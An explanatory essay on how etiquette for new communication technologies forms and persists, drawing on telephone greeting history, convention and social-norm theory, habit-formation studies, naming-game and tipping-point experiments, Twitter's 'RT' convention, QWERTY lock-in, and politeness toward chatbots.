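# How etiquette for new communication technologies forms, and whether early habits persist

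## What counts as etiquette, and what it means for it to persist

Etiquette is the set of shared expectations, written or unwritten, about considerate or proper conduct in a kind of encounter. A new communication technology creates encounters that have no such expectations yet, so its first users have to improvise. They have had to work out how to open a telephone call, how formally to answer an email, what a full stop means at the end of a text message and whether to say "please" to a smart speaker. Many people are now working out how to treat chatbots, the conversational AI systems built on large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some early habits have lasted for more than a century, while others disappeared within a few years. Companies, governments and campaigners have sometimes tried to set the etiquette for a technology while it was still new. Doing so makes most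 sense if early habits tend to persist.

Telephone users still had no agreed way to begin a call in 1877, a year after Alexander Graham Bell exhibited his invention in Philadelphia. Someone who knocks at a door has a fair idea of who will open it, but the history article *Early Telephone Etiquette* explains that neither the caller nor the person called could know beforehand who was at the other end. Bell favoured "Ahoy", other people argued for "What is wanted?" or "Are you there?", and Thomas Edison proposed "hello". *Mark Twain Satirizes "A Telephonic Conversation"*, on the teaching site History Matters, calls "hello" standard among Americans by 1880, when Twain used it in a comic sketch. The sketch is slightly awkward evidence, since the operator says "Hello!" but the woman who picks up at the other house says "Y-e-s?" Even so, telephone users seem to have settled on a lasting greeting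 in about three years, from at least four plausible options.

### Convention, social norm and habit

A convention is a way of doing something that people follow because they expect others to follow it, when another way would have worked as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two people whose telephone call is cut off. If both ring back, both hear a busy signal, and if both wait, nothing happens, so each gets a payoff of 0 in either case. If one rings back and the other waits, the conversation resumes. The person who waits gets 2, and the person who rings back gets 1 because they pay for the call.

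If everyone follows the rule "whoever rang first rings back", the conversation always resumes, and a person who is the original caller half the time averages 1.5. The opposite rule, that the person called rings back, gives the same average. But if the two people on a call follow different rules, they either both ring or both wait every time, and score 0. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Each person does best by choosing the same rule as the others, and which rule they choose matters much less.

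The philosopher David Lewis based his 1969 definition of convention on games of this sort. Roughly, a regularity is a convention in a group when everyone conforms to it and expects the others to, their preferences more or less agree, and each wants everyone to conform provided nearly all the rest do. There must also be a rival regularity that each would have wanted everyone to follow if nearly all the rest had followed it. Lewis also required that all of this be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

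A social norm is a rule people follow partly because they think others expect them to and may disapprove if they don't. In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri separates norms from merely common behaviour by asking what a person would do if their expectations of others changed. She would brush her teeth whatever others did, but she would not ask for a salary in proportion to her education if she expected her co-workers to go by seniority. She also distinguishes norms from conventions, because norms often require people to act against their narrow self-interest, and for this reason she classes rules of etiquette, like traffic rules, as conventions. That seems too narrow for the manners of communication. Saying "hello" requires no sacrifice, but answering a tedious email promptly or taking a loud call outside means accepting some inconvenience for someone else's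 benefit. Etiquette as defined above includes both kinds of behaviour.

A convention can also become a norm. Lewis argued that conventions tend to do so because, once a practice prevails, each person can see that the others expect and prefer conformity, and anyone who departs from it invites reproach. Margaret Gilbert, one of his critics, replied that this shows only a tendency, since people could in principle keep to a convention without ever thinking that anyone ought to.

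A habit is one person's automatic response to a familiar situation, and it can exist without any shared rule. Someone who types "thanks" to a chatbot while alone has nobody to disapprove if they leave it out, and may not know what other users do. They probably type it because they have so often thanked people for favours. If the same person says "please" to a voice assistant (a spoken-command system such as Siri or Alexa) because other parents in the room think children should hear it, they are following a norm. The words could be the same in both cases, so researchers cannot distinguish a norm from a habit by counting polite messages. Automatic behaviour is not proof of a habit either, because, as Bicchieri stresses, people often obey norms without thinking. A better test is her question about changed expectations, which is whether the person would carry on after learning that nobody else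 did it, or cared.

### How long a habit takes, and why a custom is different

For a single person there are measurements. Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2010), in *How are habits formed*, asked 96 volunteers, nearly all of them postgraduate students, to choose a healthy act they did not yet perform, such as eating fruit with lunch or running before dinner. The volunteers were to do it every day after the same cue for 84 days, and to rate on a website how automatic it felt. The researchers scored the ratings from 0 to 42 and fitted a curve to each person's scores:

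y = a − b·e^(−cx)

In this equation, x is the day, y the automaticity score, a the plateau that the score approaches, b the distance from the starting score to the plateau, and c the rate at which the score approaches the plateau. The median time to reach 95% of the plateau was 66 days. The middle half of the group took between 39 and 102 days, and the extremes were 18 and 254. The score rises fastest at first, and at the median rate (c = 0.042) it covers half the distance to the plateau in about 17 days. Missing a single day lowered the score by only 0.29 points on average.

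The 66-day figure is less reliable than its fame suggests. It comes from the 39 people, out of 82 with enough data, whose scores fitted the curve well, and those whose scores fitted badly had mostly performed the act less regularly. The scores are self-reported, and any time over 84 days is a projection because the study ended then. *Time to Form a Habit* (Singh, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 20 studies of health habits and found only four that gave a time. Two had medians of 59 and 66 days, the others had means of 91 to 154 days, and individual times ranged from 4 to 335 days. In the study with the 59-day median, only 23% of participants reached the threshold for a habit.

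How long a habit takes to form also depends on the kind of act. In *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation*, Buyalskaya and colleagues (2023) used gym and hospital records instead of self-reports and found that going to the gym typically took months to become a habit, while handwashing in a hospital took weeks. One likely reason is that hospital staff wash their hands many times in a shift. Writing messages is closer to handwashing in frequency, so a personal way of greeting or thanking a chatbot could plausibly become a habit within weeks of heavy use, though none of these studies measured a habit of speech.

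None of this shows how long a society takes to settle on a rule. One person can form a habit in response to a steady cue, but a convention needs many people who expect the same thing of one another. Ten thousand office workers could each end their emails automatically without agreeing on how to do it. People also start at different times. A household that got its first telephone in 1946 began forming telephone habits seventy years after Bell's exhibition. *New Telecommunications Technologies And Emergent Norms*, by the sociologist Gary Marx, describes the collective process as slow because people meet the new situation at many different times and places and are under no pressure to solve it at once.

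The telephone greeting is a partial exception, and it suggests where the pressure can come from. Somebody had to speak first on every call. The community that had to agree was also tiny in 1880, and a small group can settle a rule long before most of the population has had a chance to form the habit.

### Three senses of "persist"

A claim that an early custom persisted can be about its words, its purpose or the people who keep it up. The word "hello" has persisted. The letter-writer's "I remain, Sir, your obedient servant" has not, but its purpose has, since "best regards" similarly marks the end of a message and expresses the writer's goodwill. Linguists call both routines, meaning fixed phrases that belong to a situation. A historian who looks only for the old wording would conclude that the letter-writer's custom died out, but looking only for the purpose might make almost every custom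 seem to have persisted.

A practice persists among people when those who join later take it up. In *When does psychology drive culture?*, Morin (2011) calculates how quickly the players of playground games are replaced. In a group of children aged six to twelve, about a sixth of the members leave every year, and after six years nobody may be left who knew the original group. A game that has lasted sixty years has therefore survived about ten complete replacements of its players. Among adults, a song can last sixty years if one fifty-year-old teaches it to one small child.

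Newcomers to a group do not always keep the habits they learn from it. *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness* describes a 1961 experiment by Jacobs and Campbell in which small groups in a dark room judged how far a point of light seemed to move. The experimenters planted one to three confederates who gave an agreed false estimate, then replaced the group's members in turn with people who knew nothing of the plan. These newcomers passed the false estimate on to later newcomers, but under all the experimental conditions it decayed sharply toward the figure that groups without confederates reached. Nobody in the dark room gained anything by matching the others, and the task had a natural answer that the estimates could return to. Telephone greetings differ in both respects, so we should not expect them to decay in the same way. There is no natural greeting to return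 to, and a newcomer who invents a private one risks confusing the person at the other end.

A rule can also outlive the practice it prescribes. Gilbert gives the example, repeated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, of a social circle that has a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner parties, although few members still send them. Under Lewis's definition, a convention requires nearly everyone to conform, so this one has lapsed, but Gilbert finds that conclusion hard to accept. For historians of manners, the example is mainly a warning about evidence. An etiquette book records what its author thought proper, which may differ from what people did, and a count of what people did doesn't establish what they thought they should do.

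### The customs that failed

For each technology, we need to know what custom people settled on, how many years that took and what later changed it. These facts are much easier to collect for customs that survived. Everybody knows "hello", but few people besides historians know "What is wanted?" A sample of early customs drawn from present-day life will include only those that lasted, a problem statisticians call survivorship bias. Even if ninety out of a hundred early customs had died out within a decade, looking only at the remaining ten would suggest that early customs persist.

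The remedy is to start with a list of rules written at the time, including those that have since died out, and count how many survived. The philosopher Shaun Nichols, in *On the Genealogy of Norms* (2002), applied this method to the rules in *On Good Manners for Boys*, a sixteenth-century guide by the scholar Erasmus. As Morin describes the procedure, one group of coders judged whether each forbidden act would provoke "core disgust", a form of disgust that many psychologists think varies little between cultures. A separate group judged whether each rule was still part of the manners they knew. Most of the rules against disgusting acts had survived, while most of the others had not.

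Every rule on the list had the same famous author and the same early start, but whether each one lasted depended on what it forbade. An early start was therefore not enough to make a rule persist. The test covers only representative sections of one book, and Nichols reintroduced some survivorship bias by choosing a guide that went through 130 editions. Morin adds that a test only a few years after publication would probably have given a different result, because Erasmus's prestige would still have been supporting the weaker rules. By that standard, enough time has passed to judge telephone etiquette, and perhaps email etiquette, but not chatbot etiquette.

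### When each technology reached ordinary users

Measuring how long a habit persists also requires a starting date, and the date a technology was invented is a poor guide to when most people had to learn its etiquette.

- Telephone: Bell exhibited it in 1876. In the US Census Bureau's *Selected Communications Media* (2003), 35.0% of American households had service in 1920. The share fell to 31.3% in 1933 and passed half only in 1946, at 51.4%.
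- Email: the Pew Research Center found 14% of American adults online in 1995, of whom 72% had used email, or about one adult in ten. By March 2000 the figures were 46% and 91%, or about four in ten.
- Texting: an engineer sent the first text message in December 1992. Texting became an everyday activity in much of Europe around 2000 and in the United States some years later.
- Voice assistants: Apple put Siri on the iPhone in October 2011, and Amazon introduced Alexa, on its Echo speaker, in November 2014.
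- Chatbots: OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

The dates for voice assistants and chatbots are launch dates, which come before ordinary use, so they are not exactly comparable with the shares for the telephone and email.

If "hello" was standard by 1880, it had been standard for 66 years before most American households had a telephone, and the great majority of people who ever said it into a receiver learned it as a settled rule. Newcomers arrive at quite different rates for different technologies. According to History Matters, the United States went from about 300,000 telephones in the mid-1890s to 10.5 million by the First World War. If that growth was steady, roughly one telephone in six was new each year. By Pew's count, 39% of American internet users in March 2000 had been online for about a year or less. By August 2003, that share had fallen to 7%.

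## How a convention spreads, locks in and is displaced

Suppose everyone in a town opens telephone calls with greeting A, and a few people then start using greeting B. Each call pairs two people at random. If both use A, each gets a benefit of 1. If both use B, each gets b, which is more than 1 if B is the better greeting, perhaps because it is shorter or easier to hear. If they use different greetings, they confuse each other and get nothing.

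Let p be the share of other people who use B. Someone who uses B meets another B user with probability p, so they can expect a payoff of pb. Someone who stays with A can expect 1 − p. Changing to B pays when

pb > 1 − p, or equivalently p > 1/(1 + b)

If the two greetings are equally good (b = 1), an A user gains by switching only if more than 50% of the others use B. The threshold falls to 40% if matching on B is worth 1.5 times as much as matching on A (b = 1.5), and to 25% if it is worth three times as much (b = 3). Above the threshold, each person who switches raises p, making switching more attractive to the next. Below it, B users do better by going back to A. The first person to try B gets nothing even when b is 3, so a town can be locked in to A, staying with it indefinitely although everyone would prefer a town that used B.

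Changing may also bring its own burden, such as the effort of breaking a habit. If that burden is c per call, the threshold becomes (1 + c)/(1 + b). With b = 1.5 and c = 0.5, it rises from 40% to 60%, and if c is as large as b, no number of B users is enough. *Predicting social tipping and norm change in controlled experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler) reports a large laboratory experiment in which the wish to avoid the costs of a transition often kept people on a norm that made them worse off. Policies that gave people a common understanding of the benefits of changing helped them to switch.

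### Precedent, imitation and error

The switching rule gives the point at which people abandon a convention, but it doesn't explain how the convention formed. If two greetings are equally good and nobody has used either, people have no reason to prefer one until they know what others will do. David Lewis took this problem from the economist Thomas Schelling, who had studied games of pure coordination in 1960. Lewis answered that people choose the option that stands out to them and that they expect to stand out to others. An explicit agreement can make an option stand out, but so can precedent. If the last few calls began with A, A is the obvious choice for the next one, which becomes a further precedent. A convention can therefore form without anyone proposing it or putting it into words. According to *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone*, Lewis's book began the analysis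 of games that members of a population play repeatedly, which later became a large part of evolutionary game theory.

*Competing Topic Naming Conventions in Quora* (2019) quotes the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's 1977 definition of conventions as regularities that owe "either their origin or their durability" to solving a recurrent coordination problem. The "or" matters for etiquette because a custom can start for one reason and last for another.

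Lewis's definition also requires everyone involved to know that they all know the rule. In *The Evolution of Social Norms*, the economist H. Peyton Young (2015) describes his much less demanding model, in which people know only their own past encounters and a sample of other people's. They usually choose whatever would do best against that sample, but occasionally do something else because they are inattentive or want to experiment. In a greeting game, the best choice is generally the greeting that was more common in the sample, with some extra weight for the better one, so the process looks much like imitation with occasional mistakes.

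In one version of the model, costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. A person who reconsiders their greeting chooses x, which is either A or B, with probability

P(x) = e^(βU(x)) / (e^(βU(A)) + e^(βU(B)))

Here U(x) is the total payoff from x given what everyone else is doing, and β measures how reliably people pick the better option. Suppose ten people all greet one another with A, β is 1, and b is 1.1, so that B is slightly better. Each person has nine partners, so U(A) is 9 and U(B) is 0. Someone who reconsiders then has about a 1 in 8,100 chance of trying B. B becomes the better choice for a person only when at least five of the other nine use it, and the first few people to try it would nearly always go back to A before that happened.

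Young also proves a result about the very long run, in which even unlikely series of mistakes eventually occur. For these ten people, his formula makes everyone using B about 90 times as likely as everyone using A. People should therefore eventually settle on the better greeting, but the technology could easily disappear before they do.

The model predicts long periods without change and then sudden shifts. Young's starkest example is foot binding in China, which lasted for many centuries and then disappeared almost entirely within a generation. The model also predicts that communities with little contact will often settle on different conventions, even if they are otherwise alike. One person can sometimes change a small group's norms, especially a religious leader or village elder who can set a public example. Young adds that such people have a lot to lose if the attempt fails, so they may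 be among the least willing to try.

### Names agreed without a leader

In *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, Centola and Baronchelli (2015) tested whether real people could reach a convention with nobody in charge. They recruited participants on the web, put them in groups of 24, 48 or 96 and showed everyone in a group the same photograph of a face. In each round, the researchers paired people at random, and both members of a pair typed a name for the face without seeing the other's choice. Each earned $0.50 if the names matched and lost $0.25 if they didn't. Afterwards they saw only what their partner had typed. They did not know how many people the group had, and they earned nothing extra if the whole group agreed.

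All names paid the same, so b was 1. Whether one name won depended on who met whom. In groups of 24 where anyone could meet anyone, one name reached more than 60% of the players by round 12 and all of them between rounds 20 and 22. A group of 96 agreed about as quickly. In a survey afterwards, every respondent from these mixed groups knew the winning name, but none knew how many people were using it.

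Other groups confined each player to four fixed partners. These players began matching sooner, in some cases matching half the time by round 4, but clusters of partners then settled on different names. After 25 rounds the success rate was still no higher than 75%, and the most popular name was used by only a third of the group on average. The clusters might have merged in longer games. Even so, the comparison suggests that a technology connecting strangers, as the telephone did, will tend to produce wider conventions than one people use mainly with a few friends.

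Field evidence also suggests that who deals with whom matters. *Competing Topic Naming Conventions in Quora* summarises research by Rotabi, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Kleinberg, who used 24 years of an online archive to track the shorthand commands that scientists define when writing papers. They found that contact between co-authors over time was crucial in deciding which commands won.

### How a minority overturned an agreed name

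The naming game can also show how a convention is displaced. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people and let ten groups of 20 to 30 settle on a name. They then introduced a committed minority of confederates who kept using a different name whatever the others did.

The researchers ran the groups in five pairs, each with one group whose minority was below 25% and one whose minority was 25% or more. All the smaller minorities failed, including one of 21%, and on average only 6% of the other players were using the new name in the final round. All the larger minorities, which ranged from 25% to 31%, won over most of the other players, with final uptake between 72% and 100%. In one pair, the successful minority had only one more confederate than the one that failed.

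This result matches the 25% that the switching rule gives when b is 3, but for a different reason. The names in the experiment all paid the same, so the rule puts the threshold there at 50%, and *The 25 percent tipping point for social change*, in Atlas of Science, reports that standard stability analysis puts it at 51%. A minority half that size could win because the players relied only on recent encounters, which Centola and colleagues estimated to be roughly the last 9 to 13.

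A short memory helps a new name spread because chance can more easily make it seem like the more common one. If a quarter of a player's partners use the new name, a player who remembers 12 encounters will have met it three times on average. But about 1.4% of such players will by chance have met it at least seven times, and if they copy the more common name, they will switch. Everyone who meets them then sees the new name a little more often. If only a fifth of partners use the new name, about 0.4% of players will switch, and they are likely to switch back before others join them. Longer memories make such runs rarer. In the researchers' simulations, the threshold rose with memory, though it stayed well below 50% even for players who remembered more than 100 encounters.

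Centola and colleagues say that 25% is not a universal figure. Earlier estimates, from simulations and from observation of women in corporate leadership, ranged from 10% to 40%. In the experiment's ten groups, the threshold for this one game fell between 21% and 25%. The players had used the old name for only a short time and had no attachment to it, whereas people may have used a greeting since childhood. When the researchers gave simulated players a bias toward the established name, the threshold rose only slightly, but they did not measure how strong that bias is in ordinary life. The experiment's players also lost money on every mismatch, which is a stronger reason to conform than a moment of awkwardness on the telephone. Few real campaigners, also, are as consistent as the paid confederates who promoted the new name.

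### Seven ways to credit a tweet

Twitter is a rare case in which nearly every use of a convention outside the laboratory is on record. In its first years the service had no button for reposting someone else's message, so users who repeated a tweet had to find their own way of crediting its author. In *The Emergence of Conventions in Online Social Networks*, Kooti, Yang and colleagues (2012) tracked seven ways of giving credit, usually placed before the original author's username, across 1.7 billion public tweets from the launch in March 2006 to September 2009.

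| Form | First use | Uses by September 2009 | Share of uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| via | 16 March 2007 | 5,367,304 | 9.1% |
| HT ("heard through" or "hat tip") | 22 October 2007 | 22,657 | 0.04% |
| Retweet | 1 November 2007 | 110,616 | 0.2% |
| Retweeting | 5 January 2008 | 296,608 | 0.5% |
| RT | 25 January 2008 | 53,221,529 | 90.1% |
| R/T | 20 June 2008 | 28,658 | 0.05% |
| Recycling symbol | 16 September 2008 | 18,255 | 0.03% |

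RT won although four other forms were older, one of them by ten months. Its main advantage was probably that it was short. Twitter limited messages to 140 characters, and the first tweet to use RT was exactly that long. "Retweeting" takes eight more characters than RT, so in the greeting game's terms RT had a b above 1.

The timing suggests a tipping point. In *Predicting Emerging Social Conventions in Online Social Networks*, Kooti, Mason and colleagues (2012) estimated how likely users of each form were to switch to another. Until October 2008, this likelihood differed little among the seven forms. By February 2009, RT had hundreds of thousands of uses while its rivals had only thousands, and people then began leaving Retweeting, Retweet and R/T much faster. The researchers also tried to predict which form a given person would adopt. The date was the best predictor, well ahead of how often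 the person had seen RT and of anything about the person. People may have been following what was popular across Twitter, but the date could also reflect other changes as the service grew.

RT did not eliminate its main rival, "via". Some 750,000 people had used "via" at least once, compared with 1.8 million for RT, and Kooti and colleagues count both as widely adopted. Readers of English could understand "via" the first time they saw it, so a user lost little by differing from the majority. "Via" may also have served a slightly different purpose, because early users did not always repeat the original message exactly. Twitter introduced its own retweet button in November 2009, but *Out of vocabulary words decrease, running texts prevail and hashtags coalesce* (2015) still found that RT was the most common form, followed by "via", and that the other forms were in appreciable use.

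The recycling symbol had the most prominent backers. One of Twitter's founders advocated it and another reposted the suggestion, but it finished last, most likely because it was hard to type. Well-connected users were the first to take up all seven forms, so their influence can't explain why RT won. No form depended on any one of them, either. Kooti and colleagues found that, for RT, removing the early adopter who linked the most others to the form would have cut off only 0.5% of the early adopters they studied.

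Mason's *The Emergence of Conventions in Twitter* names three factors that seem to have mattered: how specific a form was to Twitter, how efficient it was and when people adopted it. The fuller paper, however, leaves the reasons for the success of RT and "via" to future research.

### Lock-in and the typewriter keyboard

Economists call a process path-dependent if early events, including accidents, have a lasting influence on its outcome. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, explained the idea with an urn, drawing on work by W. Brian Arthur. The urn starts with one red ball and one white ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the chance of red on the next draw is two-thirds. In this simple version, the share of red balls eventually stabilises, but it can do so at any level.

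The outcome changes if popularity has a stronger pull, for example if the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to the square of its number of balls. One red draw raises the chance of another to four-fifths, and a second raises it to nine-tenths. Arthur and his colleagues proved that in processes with unlimited increasing returns of this kind, one colour's share will approach 100%. Nobody can know at the start which colour it will be, and the first few draws matter most.

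David's example was the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of his typewriter to stop the typebars jamming and ended up with a layout close to QWERTY. The arms maker Remington acquired the manufacturing rights in 1873. At the start of the 1880s the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival typewriters soon offered other layouts, including one with ten of the most useful letters in a single row. Touch typing appeared in the late 1880s, and its first users learned it on QWERTY. By 1905 the main makers of rival machines were offering QWERTY as an option.

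David named three conditions for this kind of lock-in:

- Technical interrelatedness: a typewriter was worth more to an employer if typists already knew its layout.
- Economies of scale: each additional QWERTY typist or machine made the whole system cheaper to use, which attracted more of both.
- Quasi-irreversibility of investment: retraining a typist was expensive, while a manufacturer could change the layout of a machine cheaply.

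He concluded that the industry had standardised too early and on the wrong system. As evidence, he cited a rival keyboard that August Dvorak and a colleague patented in 1932. US Navy experiments in the 1940s had reportedly shown that retraining typists on it would pay for itself within ten days.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, replied that they could find virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse. They described the Navy study in a 1996 Reason article, *Typing Errors*. Fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak keyboards and went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%, while 18 who retrained on QWERTY gained 28%. But the study measured the Dvorak group's gain from the first test to the last, and the QWERTY group's from the average of the first four tests to the average of the last four. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the early tests alone cut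 the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. A later expert on typewriters reported that Dvorak, who owned the patent and was then a Navy officer, had run the experiment himself.

These flaws are serious enough to discredit the ten-day figure. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, goes further, arguing that QWERTY and its European variants, such as AZERTY, were highly efficient adaptations to their users' needs. David (1997), in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, answered that Liebowitz and Margolis's classification of path dependence was of little use to historians and could mislead policymakers.

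The argument is mostly about whether QWERTY was a mistake, which matters less for etiquette than for economics. If Liebowitz and Margolis are right, b was close to 1 and typists would have lost little by using QWERTY, but early events could still have decided which layout became standard and kept it there. Greetings are probably similar, since a country that answered the telephone with "ahoy" would have been no worse off.

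QWERTY also shows that a convention can outlast the need to match other people. Railway companies still have that need. According to the economic-history article *Path Dependence*, new railways nearly always took the gauge of the lines they joined, even when their engineers preferred another. Young (1996), in *The Economics of Convention*, notes that every train between Sydney and Melbourne long had to make a mechanical switch because New South Wales and Victoria used different gauges. But a typist with their own computer inconveniences almost nobody by choosing another layout. David mentioned in 1985 that the Apple IIc had a built-in switch to a layout very close to Dvorak's, and he seems to have doubted that many people would use it. People with their own computers can no longer be keeping QWERTY mainly to match other typists. Their habits and manufacturers' default layout explain it better.

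### When matching stops paying

The greeting game produces tipping and lock-in only because people gain by matching one another. A chatbot that understands any phrasing removes that gain. Suppose option A is a bare request, option B is the same request with "please", and the chatbot answers both equally well. A user gets value v_A from the first and v_B from the second, whatever other people type. The choice does not depend on the share p, so there is no tipping threshold and no lock-in. The false estimate in Jacobs and Campbell's dark-room groups decayed under similar conditions.

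A shared practice could still last, but something other than coordination would have to sustain it. Young distinguishes coordination, which needs no punishment because a mismatch itself leaves people worse off, from several other mechanisms. People may conform because they fear disapproval or want to signal something about their character. They may also use a common practice as a reference point for their own decisions.

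Disapproval and signalling both need an audience. Suppose onlookers reward a user for doing what most people do, in proportion to how many people do it. Let s be the strength of this reward. The user then gets v_A + s(1 − p) from the bare request and v_B + sp from the polite one, so "please" is the better choice when

p > 1/2 + (v_A − v_B)/(2s)

If typing "please" lowers the user's payoff by 0.2 and s is 1, the threshold is 60%. Either saying "please" or omitting it can then be a stable norm. If s falls below 0.2, the user does better by omitting "please" even when everyone else says it. s may be fairly high for a parent who talks to a smart speaker in front of the family, but it is close to zero for someone typing alone.

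Reference points can influence people even when nobody is watching. American retirement rules originally encouraged people to stop work at 65. In the early 1960s Congress changed the law so that expected benefits were essentially the same for anyone who retired between 62 and 65. Young reports that retirements still peaked at 65 until well into the 1990s, about thirty years after the financial incentive ended. A software default probably has a stronger effect, because a user who makes no decision still follows it.

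A habit can form without an audience or a default, and a solitary user may even have something close to a convention. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) argues that one person can coordinate with their past and future selves through arbitrary patterns of behaviour. For example, someone might word a recurring request to a chatbot the same way each time so that they can find the old answers later. But a private habit has no obvious way to spread. New telephone users heard how other people opened a call, whereas new chatbot users seldom see what others type, so each has to start again unless onlookers or defaults pass the practice on.

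## Telephone greetings: how a technical problem produced a lasting word

The first telephones had no bell. A wire permanently connected each pair of instruments, and a caller had to make enough noise to bring someone to the other end. Solving this problem fell to Alexander Graham Bell's assistant, Watson, who described the early attempts in *The Birth and Babyhood of the Telephone* (1928). In 1877, Charles Williams had a line between his house and the Boston workshop he owned, where Bell and Watson built their instruments. He called by thumping the telephone's diaphragm with the butt of a pencil. This worked fairly well if the other room was quiet and somebody was close by, but it damaged the instrument.

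Watson realised that working people could not hold a ten-pound telephone to their ear all day waiting for a call. He replaced the pencil with a small hammer inside the box, then with a buzzer that customers disliked, and finally with a bell that the caller rang by turning a crank.

People who heard the bell knew that someone was calling, but not who. Six to twenty stations usually shared a wire, and Watson struggled to find a signal that would call one of them "without disturbing the whole town". Even people who knew who was speaking could not know what to say. Watson remembered saying "How do you do" over the telephone to a prominent lawyer, who replied, after a long pause, "Rig a jig jig and away we go".

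### A shout in place of a bell

Bell and Watson used "ahoy" in their telephone experiments. On 9 October 1876, they tried the telephone outdoors for the first time, over a borrowed two-mile wire between Boston and Cambridge. Watson heard Bell's "ahoy" and "ahoyed back", so the word served as both call and answer. The following May, according to a local newspaper, he shouted "Hoy! Hoy! Hoy!" into the mouthpiece during a failed demonstration and got no reply.

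Thomas Edison proposed "hello" on 15 August 1877, in a letter to Thomas David, the president of a telegraph company that was about to introduce the telephone in Pittsburgh. Futility Closet's *A Social Invention* reprints the letter. Edison doubted that the telephone would need a call bell, because "Hello! can be heard 10 to 20 feet away". People then expected the line to stay open permanently, so a shout into one telephone would come out of the other. The letter is only about how a caller could attract attention, although the Hagley Library describes "hello" as Edison's proposal for answering the telephone.

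David seems to have wanted a bell anyway. In September he complained of problems with his telephone, and according to the Edison Papers' summary of *Letter from Thomas B A David to Thomas Alva Edison*, he asked for an outfit with a "switch bell and key to call with". Bells soon became standard, which removed Edison's reason for suggesting "hello".

The letter came to light only in 1987, when Allen Koenigsberg, a classics professor at Brooklyn College, found it in AT&T's archives in Manhattan. According to *THE Definitive answer to origin of "Hello"*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, he also found a journal indicating that delegates to an 1880 telephone convention wore badges with "hello" on them. If so, people in the telephone business associated the word with their trade within three years of Edison's letter.

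### How much Edison explains

Koenigsberg, who gave Edison a great deal of credit, was wrong about the age of "hello." Futility Closet quotes him saying that the explorer Henry Stanley didn't say "hello" to Dr. Livingstone when they met in 1871 because the word didn't exist. But Mental Floss' *Why Do We Answer the Phone With 'Hello'?* quotes "Hello, Jim!" from a Connecticut newspaper printed 45 years earlier, in 1826. Shapiro (2003), in *hello ! (I say goodbye)*, credits another researcher, Barry Popik, with discoveries that date the word to well before the telephone. History Matters points out that Mark Twain also used it in *Tom Sawyer*, published the year before Edison wrote to David.

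In these early years "hello" mostly expressed surprise or attracted attention, and English had many similar shouts. The Life of Words' *hello baby*, drawing on the Oxford English Dictionary, dates "hollo" and "holla" to the sixteenth century and defines "hillo" as a call to someone distant or busy. It also records "hallo" in print by 1841 and "hullo" by 1857. The University of Illinois (2009) language blog adds that people used "hello" to hail boats.

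A telephone caller had much the same task as someone shouting across a river, so many early users could have tried a hail like "hello" without hearing of Edison's letter. "Ahoy" would have worked equally well, but it was a sailor's word, and most telephone users were not sailors. In the greeting game, "hello" and its variants started with a large share of people who already knew when to shout them. The differences between these variants also made almost no difference to callers, because a listener who expected "hello" would understand "hulloa".

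Futility Closet offers a commercial explanation for the success of "hello", that Edison equipped the first exchanges. New Haven, Connecticut, fits this explanation poorly. According to UConn Library's *The World's First Telephone Directory*, George Coy opened the world's first public exchange there in January 1878, after attending a demonstration by Bell. Christie's auction notice *The Telephone Directory* says that the book Coy's company published that November included a letter from the president of the Bell Telephone Company. But the book's instructions told subscribers to say "Hulloa!" If Bell's preference had much influence anywhere, it should have been in New Haven, yet "ahoy" had lost there within about fifteen months of Edison's letter. Watson later recalled that "hello" replaced "ahoy" when the telephone came into practical use, without mentioning Edison as the cause.

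Edison may have had more influence elsewhere, since Western Union, Bell's main competitor, used his transmitter. His support probably helped people settle on one greeting sooner, but some form of "hallo" would very likely have become standard without him because so many people already used it.

The word then spread beyond the telephone. The University of Illinois blog credits the telephone with turning "hello" into an ordinary greeting, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Now You Know* (2001) reports that the word entered Merriam-Webster's Collegiate Dictionary in 1898. According to SecureLogix (2018), AT&T tried to stop people from saying "hello" on the grounds that it was rude, but the word spread anyway.

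### The closing that failed

The New Haven company's first directory, in February 1878, was a single sheet listing about 50 subscribers. The November edition was a 40-page book with 391 names and, according to Christie's, the first published instructions for using a telephone. Callers were to begin with "Hulloa!" and finish with "That is all!", and the other person was to reply "O.K." *The First Telephone Directory, and Later the First Telephone Book, are Published* gives the same three phrases.

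The book also explained how to use telephones with bells, whose callers no longer needed to shout "Hulloa!" to bring someone to the instrument. The company kept the word as a way to start talking and told the caller to say it. People still begin calls with the word, but today the person who answers usually says "hello" first.

"That is all" disappeared as a way to end calls. In Twain's comic sketch of 1880, a woman says "Good-by" five times before she hangs up, and Twain remarks that a man says it once and is finished. The joke works only if readers found "good-by" a natural way to end a call.

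The most likely reason for the difference is that English speakers already had a good way to end a conversation but no equally suitable way to begin a call. By the end, the two people knew who they were talking to and could say "good-by" as they would face to face. As Koenigsberg noted, nineteenth-century etiquette discouraged people from speaking to anyone without an introduction, but a telephone caller might have to speak before knowing who was listening.

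"That is all" may also have suited equipment that soon improved. Users of one type of New Haven telephone had to move a single instrument quickly between mouth and ear, and the company warned that "much trouble" followed when both people spoke at once. A signal that someone had finished was more useful on such a telephone than on one with a separate mouthpiece and earpiece.

The purpose of the phrase has survived better than its wording. In *Opening Up Closings* (1973), the sociologists Emanuel Schegloff and Harvey Sacks showed that people seldom go straight from a topic to "goodbye". One of them first says something like "well" or "OK", which gives the other a chance to bring up anything else. If the other person also says "OK", they exchange goodbyes. "That is all" and "O.K." served as the first step in this exchange, which people now take in words that no company chose.

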